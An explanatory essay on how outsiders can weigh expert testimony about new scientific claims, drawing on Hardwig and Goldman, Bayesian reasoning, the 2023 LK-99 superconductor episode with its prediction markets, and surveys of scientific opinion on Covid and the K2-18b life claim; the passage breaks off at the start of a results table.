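# Judging New Science from Outside: Expert Opinion and Enthusiastic Commentary

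## Why can't a non-specialist simply check the claim?

When researchers announce a surprising result, most people who hear about it cannot test it. They form a view from what others say: the researchers themselves, other specialists in the field, journalists, and commentators with no training in the subject, who are usually far more numerous. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. Whose testimony a non-specialist should believe is a question in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. The question is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

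### What checking would take

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the problem its modern form in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), where he listed things he believed without holding the evidence for them. Among them were that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one belief on the list, but not for all of them.

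Besides lacking time, a layperson may lack the competence to carry out the inquiry, and may never gain it. Hardwig describes his losing struggle with first-year calculus and suspects that he will never be able to understand the evidence for relativity. Even with the expert's evidence in hand, a layperson may be unable to judge how good it is, or even to follow how it supports the conclusion. Access to the equipment would not help much. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who imagine a layperson given free use of an observatory or a chemistry laboratory. If this person's measurement contradicted established science, the sensible conclusion would be that they had made a mistake, as students do while they learn the instruments.

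Hardwig thinks that a layperson can read up on a few chosen topics and judge them, but that someone who tried to do this for every topic would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. A layperson may think of a good objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is good, so the layperson has to accept their verdict even if the objection still seems right. However, Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer on other grounds, such as signs that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues.

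Specialists often can't check a claim either, even within their own field. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and ended up with 47 of the kind they were after. Hardwig writes that many people named on such a paper will not know where a given number in it came from. A novice, then, is anyone who lacks the knowledge to settle a question in a field by their own judgement, including experts in other fields.

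### Is the trust blind?

In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called the trust that this situation demands "at least partially blind". The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that Hardwig soon drops the word "partially". Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, takes "blind" to mean that the reasons turning a person's belief into knowledge may be ones the person lacks but justifiably believes somebody else has. Hardwig accepted this because the alternatives looked worse to him. In a field with too much evidence for one person to master, either nobody would know anything or people would know things only by ignoring most of the best evidence.

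Goldman objects that "blind" suggests the layperson has no rational ground for trust at all. He imagines someone in a parked car, eyes closed, who hears a voice nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it after looking up and seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Facts about a speaker can count for or against a claim even when the listener cannot assess the claim. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion (R, in Goldman's notation) can still have different reasons (R*) for thinking that the expert has good reasons, or better ones than a rival has.

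Goldman and Hardwig disagree less than Goldman suggests. Hardwig's 1985 paper uses nearly the same formula, in which a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. They disagree about how a layperson could get such reasons. Hardwig thought that clever questions would expose only the more obvious quacks, and that any better check on a doctor means asking other doctors, which makes the layperson depend on more experts. He granted that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them unless there is some way to rank them. Without one, the layperson must suspend belief or admit that the belief has no rational basis.

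Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe Miller's 2015 defence of Hardwig. Scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence, and a listener can't tell such an announcement from a sound one. The listener has the same reasons for trust in both cases but gains knowledge only from the sound one, so the difference must lie in evidence that someone else holds. This seems right about knowledge, but it is a weaker objection to Goldman, who asks when a novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than another. A novice can do that well and still be wrong about a particular claim.

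### What others have checked when the news arrives

Outsiders depend on other people to check a claim, so it matters how much checking has been done. Many new claims reach the public as preprints, which are papers released before peer review. In peer review, a journal's editors ask specialists to look for weaknesses in a paper's assumptions, methods and conclusions, and typically publish it only once the authors have dealt with those weaknesses. The operators of medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, warn that its papers may contain errors and that the medical community has not yet endorsed their findings.

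Peer reviewers judge a manuscript but rarely replicate the work, which would mean testing the same claim again with new data or new samples. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes replication from reproducing a result, which means running the original data through the original analysis to see whether it gives the same numbers. It also warns against relying on a single replication attempt, because one success does not guarantee that the original result was correct and one failure does not refute it.

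Expert reaction is what specialists say in public in the first days or weeks after a claim appears, long before anyone has replicated it. In Britain, the Science Media Centre, which connects scientists with journalists, collects a good deal of it. The Centre persuades specialists to drop everything and comment on breaking news, and it can approach them before a journal publishes a paper, so they have some time to read it. It exists partly because reporters on a deadline struggle to find the right scientist, and "availability can sometimes win out over expertise".

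Scientific consensus, the agreement of a large majority of relevant specialists who have examined the evidence, takes longer to form than expert reaction and carries more weight. In *consilience convergence and consensus*, the anthropologist John Hawks describes an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*. Thorp uses "consensus" to mean that independent lines of evidence have led to the same conclusion. He complains that the public takes it to mean the result of an opinion poll, which opponents can discredit by finding a few scientists who disagree. A week-old claim can have plenty of expert reaction but no consensus in Thorp's sense, although there may be a long-standing consensus about facts that the claim contradicts.

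### Two experts who disagree

Goldman defines experts as people who have far more true beliefs about their field than most people do, and the skill to find true answers to new questions. They must also have enough true beliefs to meet some absolute threshold, so knowing more than others is not sufficient. Expertise differs from a reputation for it, which charlatans can have and unrecognised geniuses lack.

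Grundmann's *Experts*, a chapter on what experts are and how laypeople can identify them, uses an imagined case to show why the skill has to be the person's own. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can therefore give true answers on demand, but he is not a mathematician. A commentator who accurately relays what a specialist thinks is in the same position, and is worth hearing but does not provide a second opinion.

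Goldman's central problem concerns a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. A physicist can judge another physicist partly by comparing the other's answers with her own. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use in this way. Much of what the two experts say will be esoteric, meaning that it belongs to the field and a novice cannot determine whether it is true, as he could with an exoteric statement. A statement in plain language can still be esoteric. Anyone can understand a headline that a new material carries electricity without resistance at room temperature, but understanding it does not help a reader determine whether it is true.

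The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is a prediction that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can infer that this person has knowledge and a method that others lack, without learning the method. Similarly, a customer who has no idea what is wrong with an air-conditioning system can still see that it runs after the technician has worked on it. This partly answers Hardwig's worry, since in these cases the layperson checks one expert without asking another.

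Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between the two:

- Each expert offers arguments, and the novice can note how well each one answers the other's.
- Other experts may agree with one side or the other.
- People able to judge expertise may have appraised the two, either directly or through the degrees and other credentials that they award.
- One of the experts may have interests or biases that bear on the question.
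- Each expert may have a track record, meaning past answers that the novice can compare with what turned out to be true.

### How far an opinion should move a belief

Two ideas from probability theory let us judge how much weight any of this evidence deserves. A claim's prior probability is how likely it is before we consider the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

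Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in a flat on an ordinary evening. A dangerous fire breaks out on one evening in 10,000. The alarm sounds on 95 per cent of evenings with a fire, and burnt toast or steam sets it off on 1 per cent of evenings without one. The alarm is 95 times as probable with a fire as without, so its likelihood ratio is 95. Multiplying the prior odds of a fire, 1 to 9,999, by this ratio gives odds of 95 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1 per cent, so the cause is probably toast or steam. Now suppose the owner fell asleep with a pan of oil on a lit stove, and that this leads to a fire one time in ten. The same likelihood ratio turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 95 to 9, a probability of about 91 per cent.

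Goldman treats an expert's opinion as evidence whose strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the expert would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would believe it if it were false. Someone who greets every announcement with delight has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their delight should not change the odds that the claim is true. Agreement among several experts is stronger evidence than one expert's opinion only if they are not simply repeating each other.

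The prior is harder to estimate than in the smoke alarm example because the outsider isn't given a figure. One common approach is to look at how similar claims have fared. The National Academies' committee lists the plausibility of a hypothesis before the experiment among the factors that affect whether a result replicates. In the replication studies it examined, the share of results that held up ranged from fewer than one in five to more than three in four. The studies used different criteria for success, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the spread is wide enough that an outsider's prior depends heavily on which earlier claims seem similar.

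### A new claim and a new field

A new claim can come from an old field. Physicists had studied superconductors for more than a century when, in 2023, a Korean team presented LK-99 as one that worked at room temperature. An outsider facing such a claim can ask people who have already been right about many related questions. A new field is one where no group yet has a tested record of correct answers. It may have books, conferences and confident specialists, but there is still no way to tell whether any of the specialists know what they are talking about.

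Grundmann contrasts Ptolemy with the phrenologist Franz Gall. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, although he did not know that the Earth goes round the Sun. Gall claimed to read personality from the shape of the skull, and he was never an expert because nobody can competently assess personality that way.

The lack of a track record weakens Goldman's other sources too. On his account, credentials, appraisals and the number of experts on each side carry weight because people who have proved themselves by results can train others and vouch for them. If nobody has yet proved themselves, a degree in the subject shows only that its holder satisfied people whose own competence is untested. A layperson can still hear the arguments, and interests and biases are still worth looking for. Hardwig held that in the extreme case, where a layperson does not know who the experts are and has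 no way to find out, rational deference is impossible.

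## What happened when specialists and enthusiasts disagreed about LK-99?

On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and several colleagues posted two preprints claiming that a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Lee and Kim, of a Seoul start-up called the Quantum Energy Research Centre, had named it LK-99 after their initials and the year 1999. Millions of people heard about it within days. By the middle of August, specialists had worked out what had misled the team. Journalists, bloggers and betting sites left dated records of the weeks in between, so we can check what an outsider could have known at the time.

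### What the Korean team reported

An ordinary wire resists an electric current because its electrons bounce off atoms. In a superconductor below its critical temperature, the electrons pair up and travel with no resistance. Aluminium must be cooled to about one degree above absolute zero for this to happen, according to Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* (27 July). In 1987 physicists found materials that superconduct at 77 kelvin (−196 °C), which cheap liquid nitrogen can reach. Some hydrogen compounds superconduct at much higher temperatures, but only under more than a million atmospheres of pressure. At ordinary pressure the record was about −135 °C, and Lee and Kim's team claimed 127 °C for LK-99.

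*Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), a later laboratory study, lists the original team's main evidence: a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet, strong repulsion of magnetic fields at temperatures up to 350 K, a magnetic change near 400 K, a sharp drop in electrical resistance, and sudden jumps in voltage as the current through the sample rose. The resistance fell steeply around 378 K (105 °C) and came close to zero around 333 K. The original team also published a recipe that called for common ingredients and a furnace, so other laboratories could try it at once.

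The two preprints overlapped but had different author lists. Hyun-Tak Kim, a physicist at the College of William and Mary in Virginia, co-wrote the one with six authors. Vice reported his complaint that the three-author preprint, which went viral, contained "many defects" and had gone online without his knowledge.

The video was the most striking evidence, but it proved much less than it seemed to. A superconductor expels magnetic fields (the Meissner effect), which can make it float above a magnet. But diamagnetic materials that aren't superconductors also repel magnetic fields, though more weakly. Graphite can float above a magnet, and so can frogs and strawberries if the field is strong enough. Ferromagnetic materials such as iron can also appear to float, as when iron filings stand on end on a magnet.

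In the Korean video, one edge of the sample seemed to stick to the magnet. Derrick VanGennep, a former condensed-matter researcher at Harvard who now works in finance, pointed out that people can spin a levitating superconductor or even hold it upside down. He glued iron filings to a pellet of graphite shavings and filmed it behaving just as LK-99 had, according to Garisto's report for *Nature*, *How Science Sleuths Showed LK-99 Isn't a Superconductor* (2023). Hyun-Tak Kim said the sample levitated only partly because it was imperfect. That was possible, but a sample containing some ordinary magnetic material would look the same, so the video was only weak evidence of superconductivity, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

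### What specialists said in the first ten days

Specialists' doubts were in print by 27 July. James Hamlin, a physicist at the University of Florida, told Scientific American that one of the magnetic measurements did not look like those he was used to making. Douglas Natelson of Rice University read through the preprints during his interview and noticed that both plotted the same magnetic data, but on vertical scales that differed by a factor of about 7,000. The article also described earlier claims of room-temperature superconductivity that had come to nothing, including claims about copper chloride, ammonia-based compounds, and sandwiches of aluminium and carbon. More recently, Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester had made several such claims, which were followed by retractions and allegations of misconduct.

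In late July, an editor described "widespread scepticism in the physics community" in Physics World's *Have scientists in Korea discovered the first room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor?* One physicist told the magazine that the sample in the video was strongly diamagnetic even when it was not supposed to be superconducting, so it might float because of diamagnetism alone.

Susannah Speller and Chris Grovenor, professors of materials at Oxford, made the most specific objection in a collection of reactions that Science Media Centre Spain published the week after the preprints came out. If much of the sample had become superconducting, they wrote, its magnetisation should have changed sharply at the same temperature as its resistance, and its heat capacity should have shown an anomaly there. The data showed neither. They accepted that something abrupt happened at around 100 °C,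 but they didn't think the team had shown it was superconductivity.

Leni Bascones, who specialises in superconductors at the Materials Science Institute of Madrid, wanted measurements over a wider range of temperatures and thought some statements in the second preprint were wrong. Amalia Coldea, at Oxford, found the results "potentially exciting" but wanted many groups to verify them.

A few specialists were more hopeful. On 29 July, Slashdot's *Many Physicists 'Skeptical' of Spectacular Superconductor Claims* (2023) quoted a report in *Science* in which the physicist Nadya Mason speculated that the material might hit "the sweet spot" for an unconventional superconductor. Mohammad Yazdani-Asrami, an engineer at Glasgow, spoke of a glimmer of hope but wanted other laboratories to reproduce the result.

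Anyone who looked at the time could find the specialists' doubts and their reasons. On 31 July, Steven Novella, a neurologist who is as much an outsider to superconductivity as most readers, wrote a post for The NESS (2023), a sceptics' site. He read the specialists as sceptical and concluded that the claim was probably wrong. However, journalists and press officers chose which specialists to ask, so they are not a random sample. None of the specialists ruled the claim out or put a number on their doubt.

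Readers could also easily mistake a remark about the claim's importance for support. Grovenor, who had co-signed the objection about magnetisation, told another reporter that a patent on a practical room-temperature superconductor would be of "incalculable value", according to The Week's *LK-99*. In the Spanish collection, the power engineer Stuart Bradley wrote almost entirely about possible uses, such as smaller wind turbines and cheaper electricity transmission, and said little about whether LK-99 worked.

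Some scientists on Twitter and LinkedIn attacked the preprints for their typos. Critics also complained that one of the X-ray plots was squashed and that the text had been prepared in Microsoft Word. The blogger Malinowski discussed these complaints on 30 July in *Too many typos for superconductivity?*, which gave the example of "Volt" written for voltage. Malinowski agreed that bad formatting is often a good reason to skip a paper, but objected to treating it as proof that the paper was wrong. The authors might have been in a hurry or had little English, and outsiders sometimes find new materials because so much of that work is trial and error.

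Malinowski's other point was that a paper deserves attention if the probability that it is right, multiplied by its importance if right, is high enough. By this test, typos can be reason enough to ignore a minor paper. They also make a claim of room-temperature superconductivity less likely to be right, but the claim would be so important if true that the paper still deserves attention. This seems to me a good reason to investigate LK-99, but not a reason to believe the claim. The mismatch that Natelson found is also stronger evidence against the paper than a misspelt label, because at least one of the two plots must have had the wrong scale.

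### Videos, home furnaces and a theoretical paper

Most people heard about LK-99 from someone other than a physicist. On 25 July Alex Kaplan, who ran a frozen coffee start-up and had an undergraduate degree in physics, posted a tweet about it that drew some 30 million views. Venture capitalists joined in, according to Vice's *Viral Superconductor Study Claims to 'Open a New Era for Humankind.'*, and amateurs, including Andrew McCalip, an engineer in California, began to document their attempts to make the material. On 1 August a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China posted a video of a tiny speck of LK-99 half-floating, which also went viral. Other, unverified levitation videos circulated too.

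On 31 July, Kumar, Karn and Awana (2023) reported the first published attempt to follow the recipe, at India's National Physical Laboratory, in *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99*. They began hopefully, writing that copper seemed to have "done the magic once again", but their sample showed no bulk superconductivity, and a strong magnet attracted it weakly instead of repelling it.

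The other was a calculation by Sinéad Griffin, a staff scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States. She found that if copper atoms replaced lead atoms at one particular place in the crystal, the material would have flat bands, which are energy ranges in which electrons move slowly and can interact strongly. Flat bands sometimes accompany superconductivity. Griffin posted the paper on Twitter with a clip of Barack Obama dropping a microphone, and fans of LK-99 were elated (Harris, 2023, *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests*).

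Griffin's calculation could not show that anyone had made a superconductor. It started from a crystal structure that nobody had confirmed, and many materials with unusual electrons do not superconduct at room temperature. She had also found that copper would more easily go into a different place in the crystal, where it would produce no flat bands. Enthusiasts could take this as a reason to discount failed replications, since the laboratories might have put the copper in the wrong place. This argument had some merit because the recipe was vague. Ross Colman, who took part in a replication attempt at Charles University in Prague, complained that it left out the dimensions of the equipment and how the temperature should change between stages. But each failure people dismissed this way no longer counted as a test of the claim.

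### Five questions on four forecasting sites

In a prediction market, people bet on an outcome, so that the price can be read as a probability. Several such markets opened on LK-99, and they asked different things:

- Manifold, where people bet play money, asked *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) The question's creator wanted a convincing demonstration of zero resistance, the Meissner effect and a phase change, would accept a preprint, and promised to defer to a consensus of specialists.
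- Polymarket, which takes real money, required two replications by independent researchers before the end of 2023, according to the rule that nishio, in *Polymarket*, copied out.
- Kalshi, a legal American market, would pay out for any room-temperature superconductor, whether or not it was LK-99. But Kalshi's *Room-temp superconductor validated in 2024?* required a paper in a well-ranked peer-reviewed journal.
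- Metaculus, where people submit forecasts without betting, opened *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery of room-temperature* (2023) on 26 July. On 1 August it added *Will any peer-reviewed replication attempt before 2025 confirm the discovery of room-temperature* (2023).

Accounts differ on how high prediction-market prices went. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *LK-99 as a cautionary tale for prediction markets*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel reports that Manifold briefly reached almost 90 per cent on 25 July, possibly because few people had yet bet, and was at 66 per cent at 11 pm on 31 July. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the peaks on Polymarket and Kalshi in the 40s to 50s, although the scale on Kalshi's own price chart stops at 40 per cent. On Metaculus, 417 people forecast the result of the first replication attempt, with a combined estimate of 10 per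 cent and a range of 4 to 27 per cent.

Much of the gap between Metaculus and the others may come from the rules, since a real superconductor that is hard to make could fail in the first laboratory to try it and succeed in the tenth. On 31 July Alexander noticed that two of the big markets were within one percentage point of each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, he took this as a sign that the markets were working, on a hard question "without an obvious prior". But bettors on both sites were reading the same posts, so their agreement was weak evidence of that.

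### Copper sulphide

Over the next fortnight, researchers found ordinary explanations for each of the main signs of superconductivity. On 7 August a team at Peking University reported that some of its own samples half-levitated because they were ferromagnetic. The magnet pushed one end up, but not hard enough to lift the whole piece. The team found no superconductivity, but it couldn't explain the drop in resistance that the Korean researchers had measured.

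The Korean team had reported that LK-99's resistivity fell tenfold, from about 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres, at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a University of Illinois chemist who specialises in copper sulphide, told Garisto that he recognised the temperature at once. Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C, and below that temperature its resistivity drops steeply if it has been in contact with air. The recipe for LK-99 produces 17 parts of spare copper and 5 parts of spare sulphur for every part of LK-99, and the Korean team had itself reported copper sulphide in its sample.

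A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested whether copper sulphide could explain the drop in resistivity and reported its results on 8 August. One sample, heated in a vacuum, contained 5 per cent copper sulphide, and another, heated in air, contained 70 per cent. As they cooled, the first sample's resistivity rose smoothly, while the second's dropped sharply near 112 °C, much as the Korean team had seen. Michael Fuhrer, a physicist at Monash University in Melbourne, called this the nail in the coffin for LK-99.

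Specialists could tell that the evidence was inadequate well before anyone could tell what was wrong with it. Speller and Grovenor had correctly said about two weeks earlier that an abrupt change around 100 °C might not be superconductivity. But identifying the change took someone who knew copper sulphide, which superconductivity specialists don't need to know about.

A group from Princeton and several European institutions examined its best LK-99 crystal with X-rays and found at least three components. It also calculated that the electrons in the flat bands would be stuck in place, which favours magnetism over superconductivity. On 14 August a team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart reported that it had grown pure LK-99 crystals by a method that kept sulphur out of the reaction. The crystals were purple and transparent, and their resistance of millions of ohms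 showed that pure LK-99 is an insulator.

Some uncertainty remained about the original samples, which the Korean team had not shared. Colman still saw "a spark of hope" that some rare impurity in them was a superconductor. Fuhrer thought this possibility was no longer worth considering once there was a simple alternative explanation, but he considered the team competent scientists who had been fooled in a subtle way.

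### Was it obvious at the time?

On 28 August Alexander took back his praise for the markets. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), he argued that their prices had tracked media hype when they should have tracked expert opinion. As evidence, he said that the smartest physicists he knew had all been very sceptical, and that he had made a profit betting $100 on Kalshi and 10,000 units of Manifold's play money against LK-99. He added that the biggest bets against the claim on Manifold came from people with good forecasting records or a reputation among forecasters, while the biggest bets in favour came from unknown users.

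This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Nobody else can check what his physicist friends thought, and one person's winning bet could be luck. The list of bettors shows that good forecasters doubted the claim, but few of them, if any, were specialists in superconductivity. Alexander also drew up the list after the outcome was known, and some of the people on it might have bet late. His post of 31 July also weakens his case, because in it he called the question really difficult.

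Hoel's evidence is better because it includes times. Google searches and the Manifold price both rose around 25 July and peaked around 1 August. The price reached its 66 per cent peak within minutes of a second viral tweet by Kaplan, at 10.52 pm, which linked to a theoretical preprint and called it huge. Hoel guesses that almost nobody betting could have understood the preprint. He also compares LK-99 with a peer-reviewed claim that an American-led team published in *Nature* that March. The *Nature* claim never held such high prices, although he thinks it was the stronger of the two. That comparison is less convincing because few people had bet on the *Nature* claim.

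A Manifold employee who posts as akrolsmir largely agreed with Hoel, and had made the largest profit on the market by betting against LK-99. New arrivals from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for about a week. Twice as many people bet for the claim as against it, but those who bet against it staked about three times as much each, and only that kept the price from going higher.

Another reader at The Intrinsic Perspective replied that hindsight makes the story look clearer than it was. The reader argued that many experts had thought the claim plausible, or teams all over China would not have raced to replicate it. Mason's remarks and the hopeful opening of the Indian preprint lend this some support. But the race is poor evidence that the teams believed the claim. The recipe was cheap and the potential reward enormous, so by Malinowski's reasoning a laboratory could sensibly try it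 while expecting to fail. Colman said that his group had wanted to be part of history if the breakthrough turned out to be real.

An outsider who read the dated statements on 31 July could not have known that LK-99 would fail, and might reasonably have given it a small chance, but it is hard to see how they could have arrived at 66 per cent. Some specialists also disliked the doubters' confidence. Johnpierre Paglione considered LK-99 dead by the time Brumfiel interviewed him for NPR, the American public radio network, but he was as frustrated by the scoffing as by the hype, because such judgements normally take much longer than a week. Wise (2023) reported in *The Floating Speck That Promised to Change the World* that Leslie Schoop, a chemist in the Princeton group, blamed the frenzy on the Korean authors, who had called their preprint "The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor".

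The claim came back in 2024, when Chinese researchers reported signs of superconductivity in a related material at about −23 °C. One post about it drew 4.1 million views. Peter Armitage, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Wise for *I Almost Sound Like a Crazy Person* that the chance the researchers had found anything to do with superconductivity was "almost zero". Manifold's question closed in January 2025, and its creator resolved it as "no" after a final search of the literature.

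## How can an outsider find out what the experts think?

Nobody counted how many superconductivity researchers believed the LK-99 claim, so outsiders had to guess from a dozen or so published remarks. We know more about what experts thought of a claim from April 2025, when a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan, an astronomer at Cambridge, reported the "strongest hints yet" of biological activity outside the solar system. The team had used the James Webb Space Telescope to detect signs of dimethyl sulphide, or the related dimethyl disulphide, in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet 124 light years away. On Earth these gases come almost entirely from living things, mainly marine plankton. Eight days after the paper came out, a group led by a philosopher began polling astrobiologists, who study possible life elsewhere. We can compare what specialists said in the news with what several hundred of them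 thought.

### Quotations in news reports

News stories quote experts within hours. The New York Times (2025) covered the claim on 16 April and included warnings from outside researchers. The next day *Nature* described "floods of scepticism" in a story that Scientific American reprinted as *Why Astronomers Are Not Sold on New Alien Life Claims*. None of the six outside specialists who commented thought the team had found life. Stephen Schmidt of Johns Hopkins University called the data noisy. Joshua Krissansen-Totton of the University of Washington thought a lifeless planet was still the simplest explanation.

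Journalists seem to have looked for people who had recently worked on the same question. Schmidt and his colleagues had re-analysed the Cambridge team's earlier claim, from 2023, and found no sign of the molecules. Eleanor Browne, a chemist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had led experiments that made dimethyl sulphide without any living thing. Christopher Glein, a geochemist who appeared in the New York Times, had posted a paper that week arguing that K2-18b might be a mass of rock with an ocean of magma. They were well placed to judge the claim, but they had all just published work that counted against it, so they weren't a representative sample of the field.

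A reader who follows several outlets can also count the same expert twice. Laura Kreidberg of the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy spoke to *Nature* and appeared in Science News' *A claimed hint of alien life whips up spirited debate*. Glein appeared again in Gizmodo's *Did scientists detect life on another planet?*. Headlines and summaries can also mislead. The line under Scientific American's headline called scientists "divided", which hardly fits the six people in the story.

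The Durham philosopher Peter Vickers, who led the polling, complains that a few quotations rarely show what the wider community thinks. If a report quotes one optimist and one pessimist, opinion in the field could be anything from evenly split to almost unanimous.

### Collected reactions

A science media centre usually has a set of expert comments ready within a day. The London centre had more than 3,000 experts on its database by 2018 (Science Media Centre, 2018). It picks them for their expertise and for their willingness and ability to talk to the media, so specialists who dislike publicity are probably missing. The centre concentrates on big, breaking stories, so it may not collect comments on a claim that never makes the headlines.

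These collections improve on news reports by printing each comment at length, with the reasons and conditions that a reporter might cut, and by asking commentators to declare their interests. However, they can be very small. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on a three-sigma probability event of biological activity* contains three comments on K2-18b. Jeffrey Kargel of the Planetary Science Institute found the idea that the gases pointed to life "compelling, though not totally persuasive". David Clements, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, called the work a step in the right direction but wanted a much stronger signal.

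Stephen Burgess, a group leader at Cambridge, explained the statistics and gave no opinion about the planet. The team had reported a three-sigma result, meaning noise alone would produce a signal that strong about 0.3 per cent of the time. Burgess compared this to getting the same side on ten coin tosses in a row. The usual standard for a discovery is five sigma, which he compared to getting the same side on twenty. He added that no level of statistical significance rules out a flaw in the experiment.

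Someone who read only the London centre's page would have found comments from two mildly encouraging specialists and a statistician, while a reader of *Nature* on the same day would have found six critics. Neither reader could have known which group was typical. Reading a second collection of comments would not have helped much, because the page that Science Media Centre Spain posted before noon on 17 April reused Clements's comment.

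### Asking 20,085 scientists one question

Without a survey, the public can badly misjudge what specialists think. Coda Story, an online magazine, describes a 2022 study from the Czech Republic, where people believed only half of doctors trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. A survey of 9,650 doctors had put the figure at 90 per cent. Vickers wanted an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus to measure scientific opinion routinely.

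Vickers's first attempt to poll scientists failed. In June 2022 he emailed scientists at Durham and asked whether they agreed that colours don't exist in the external world and are only a way in which humans represent it. He expected a consensus, since textbooks explain that grass isn't really green and merely reflects light of a certain wavelength. Instead his colleagues argued about what the question meant, some saying that colour was an objective property of grass and others that only the light was physical. They could agree on all the physics and still vote differently, because the answer depended on what they meant by colour. The votes were nearly useless as a measure of scientific opinion, but so many people replied that Vickers thought the method could work with a better question.

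Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe the full version in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024). Five people at Durham spent four months collecting scientists' names and public email addresses from 30 institutions in 12 countries. They included only clear cases, generally people with a university post and a doctorate in a relevant field, and left out scientists in industry. At almost every institution, a local coordinator, usually a philosopher of science, then emailed the scientists there, because the team thought people would be more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger.

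The very short email linked to a page with one claim, that science had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19. Scientists chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree", and voting took about ten seconds. Each link allowed one vote and recorded only the voter's institution and broad field. To protect anonymity, the team left out any field with fewer than ten scientists at an institution. The coordinators sent the emails in June 2023 and a reminder two weeks later, and voting closed after four weeks.

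Of the 20,085 scientists invited to take part in the Covid survey, 6,807 (33.9 per cent) replied, which is a high rate for a survey of scientists. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Moher, 2024) reports usable answers from only 7 per cent of the 23,234 people invited. The leading survey of scientists about climate change reached 25 per cent. In the Covid survey, physicists replied most often (38.3 per cent), followed by biologists (38.2), Earth scientists (37.0), chemists (34.3) and health scientists (28.1). The team suspects that many health scientists also treat patients and delete unsolicited surveys.

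Overall, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed with the statement. Field made little difference, and physicists, at 93.5 per cent, agreed slightly more often than the average. The total looks low for something that hardly any scientist disputes. Vickers and colleagues suggest several reasons besides real disagreement:

- Some scientists think that nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt.
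- One participant said that a virus triggered Covid but that lifestyle and other illnesses also helped to cause it.
- Some people enjoy being contrary, or click without paying attention.
- "Strongly disagree" came first in the list of answers, which may have nudged a few people towards it.

Wording mattered a great deal in Argentina, where only 78 per cent of the scientists at the national research council, CONICET, had agreed. About six months later the team emailed them again with a Spanish sentence that translates as "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus". Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. Fewer people answered and some time had passed, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but the scientists are unlikely to have changed their minds about the cause of Covid in six months. The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" can sound awkward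 to scientists in Argentina, and the coordinator had introduced herself as a philosopher, so some may have thought she was testing their grasp of philosophy.

Vickers and colleagues advise against reading a survey percentage on its own. They treat 93 per cent as a strong consensus when measured by their method, and would compare later surveys with that figure instead of with 100 per cent.

### Asking about extraterrestrial life

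By October 2023 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists. In January 2025 Linköping University (2025), a member, reported that the project was still looking for permanent funding. The project now runs from Durham as the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation, or C-SCOPE, and tests every survey on a group of 116 scientists before sending it out.

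The team has polled astrobiologists most often. Between February and June 2024, it asked 521 of them whether extraterrestrial life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist somewhere in the universe, and 86.6 per cent agreed (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, 2025, *Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*). In *Do aliens exist?*, Vickers admits that scientists had no direct evidence, but argues that the number of habitable places in the universe is indirect evidence.

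The K2-18b survey went to 1,270 astrobiologists on 25 April 2025, with the statement "Scientists have probably found extraterrestrial life on exoplanet K2-18b". In September the team asked a similar question about Cheyava Falls, a rock on Mars with spots that microbes might have made, 13 days after NASA announced the finding. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, give these results:

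| Response | K2-18b (496 replies) | Cheyava Falls (424 replies) |
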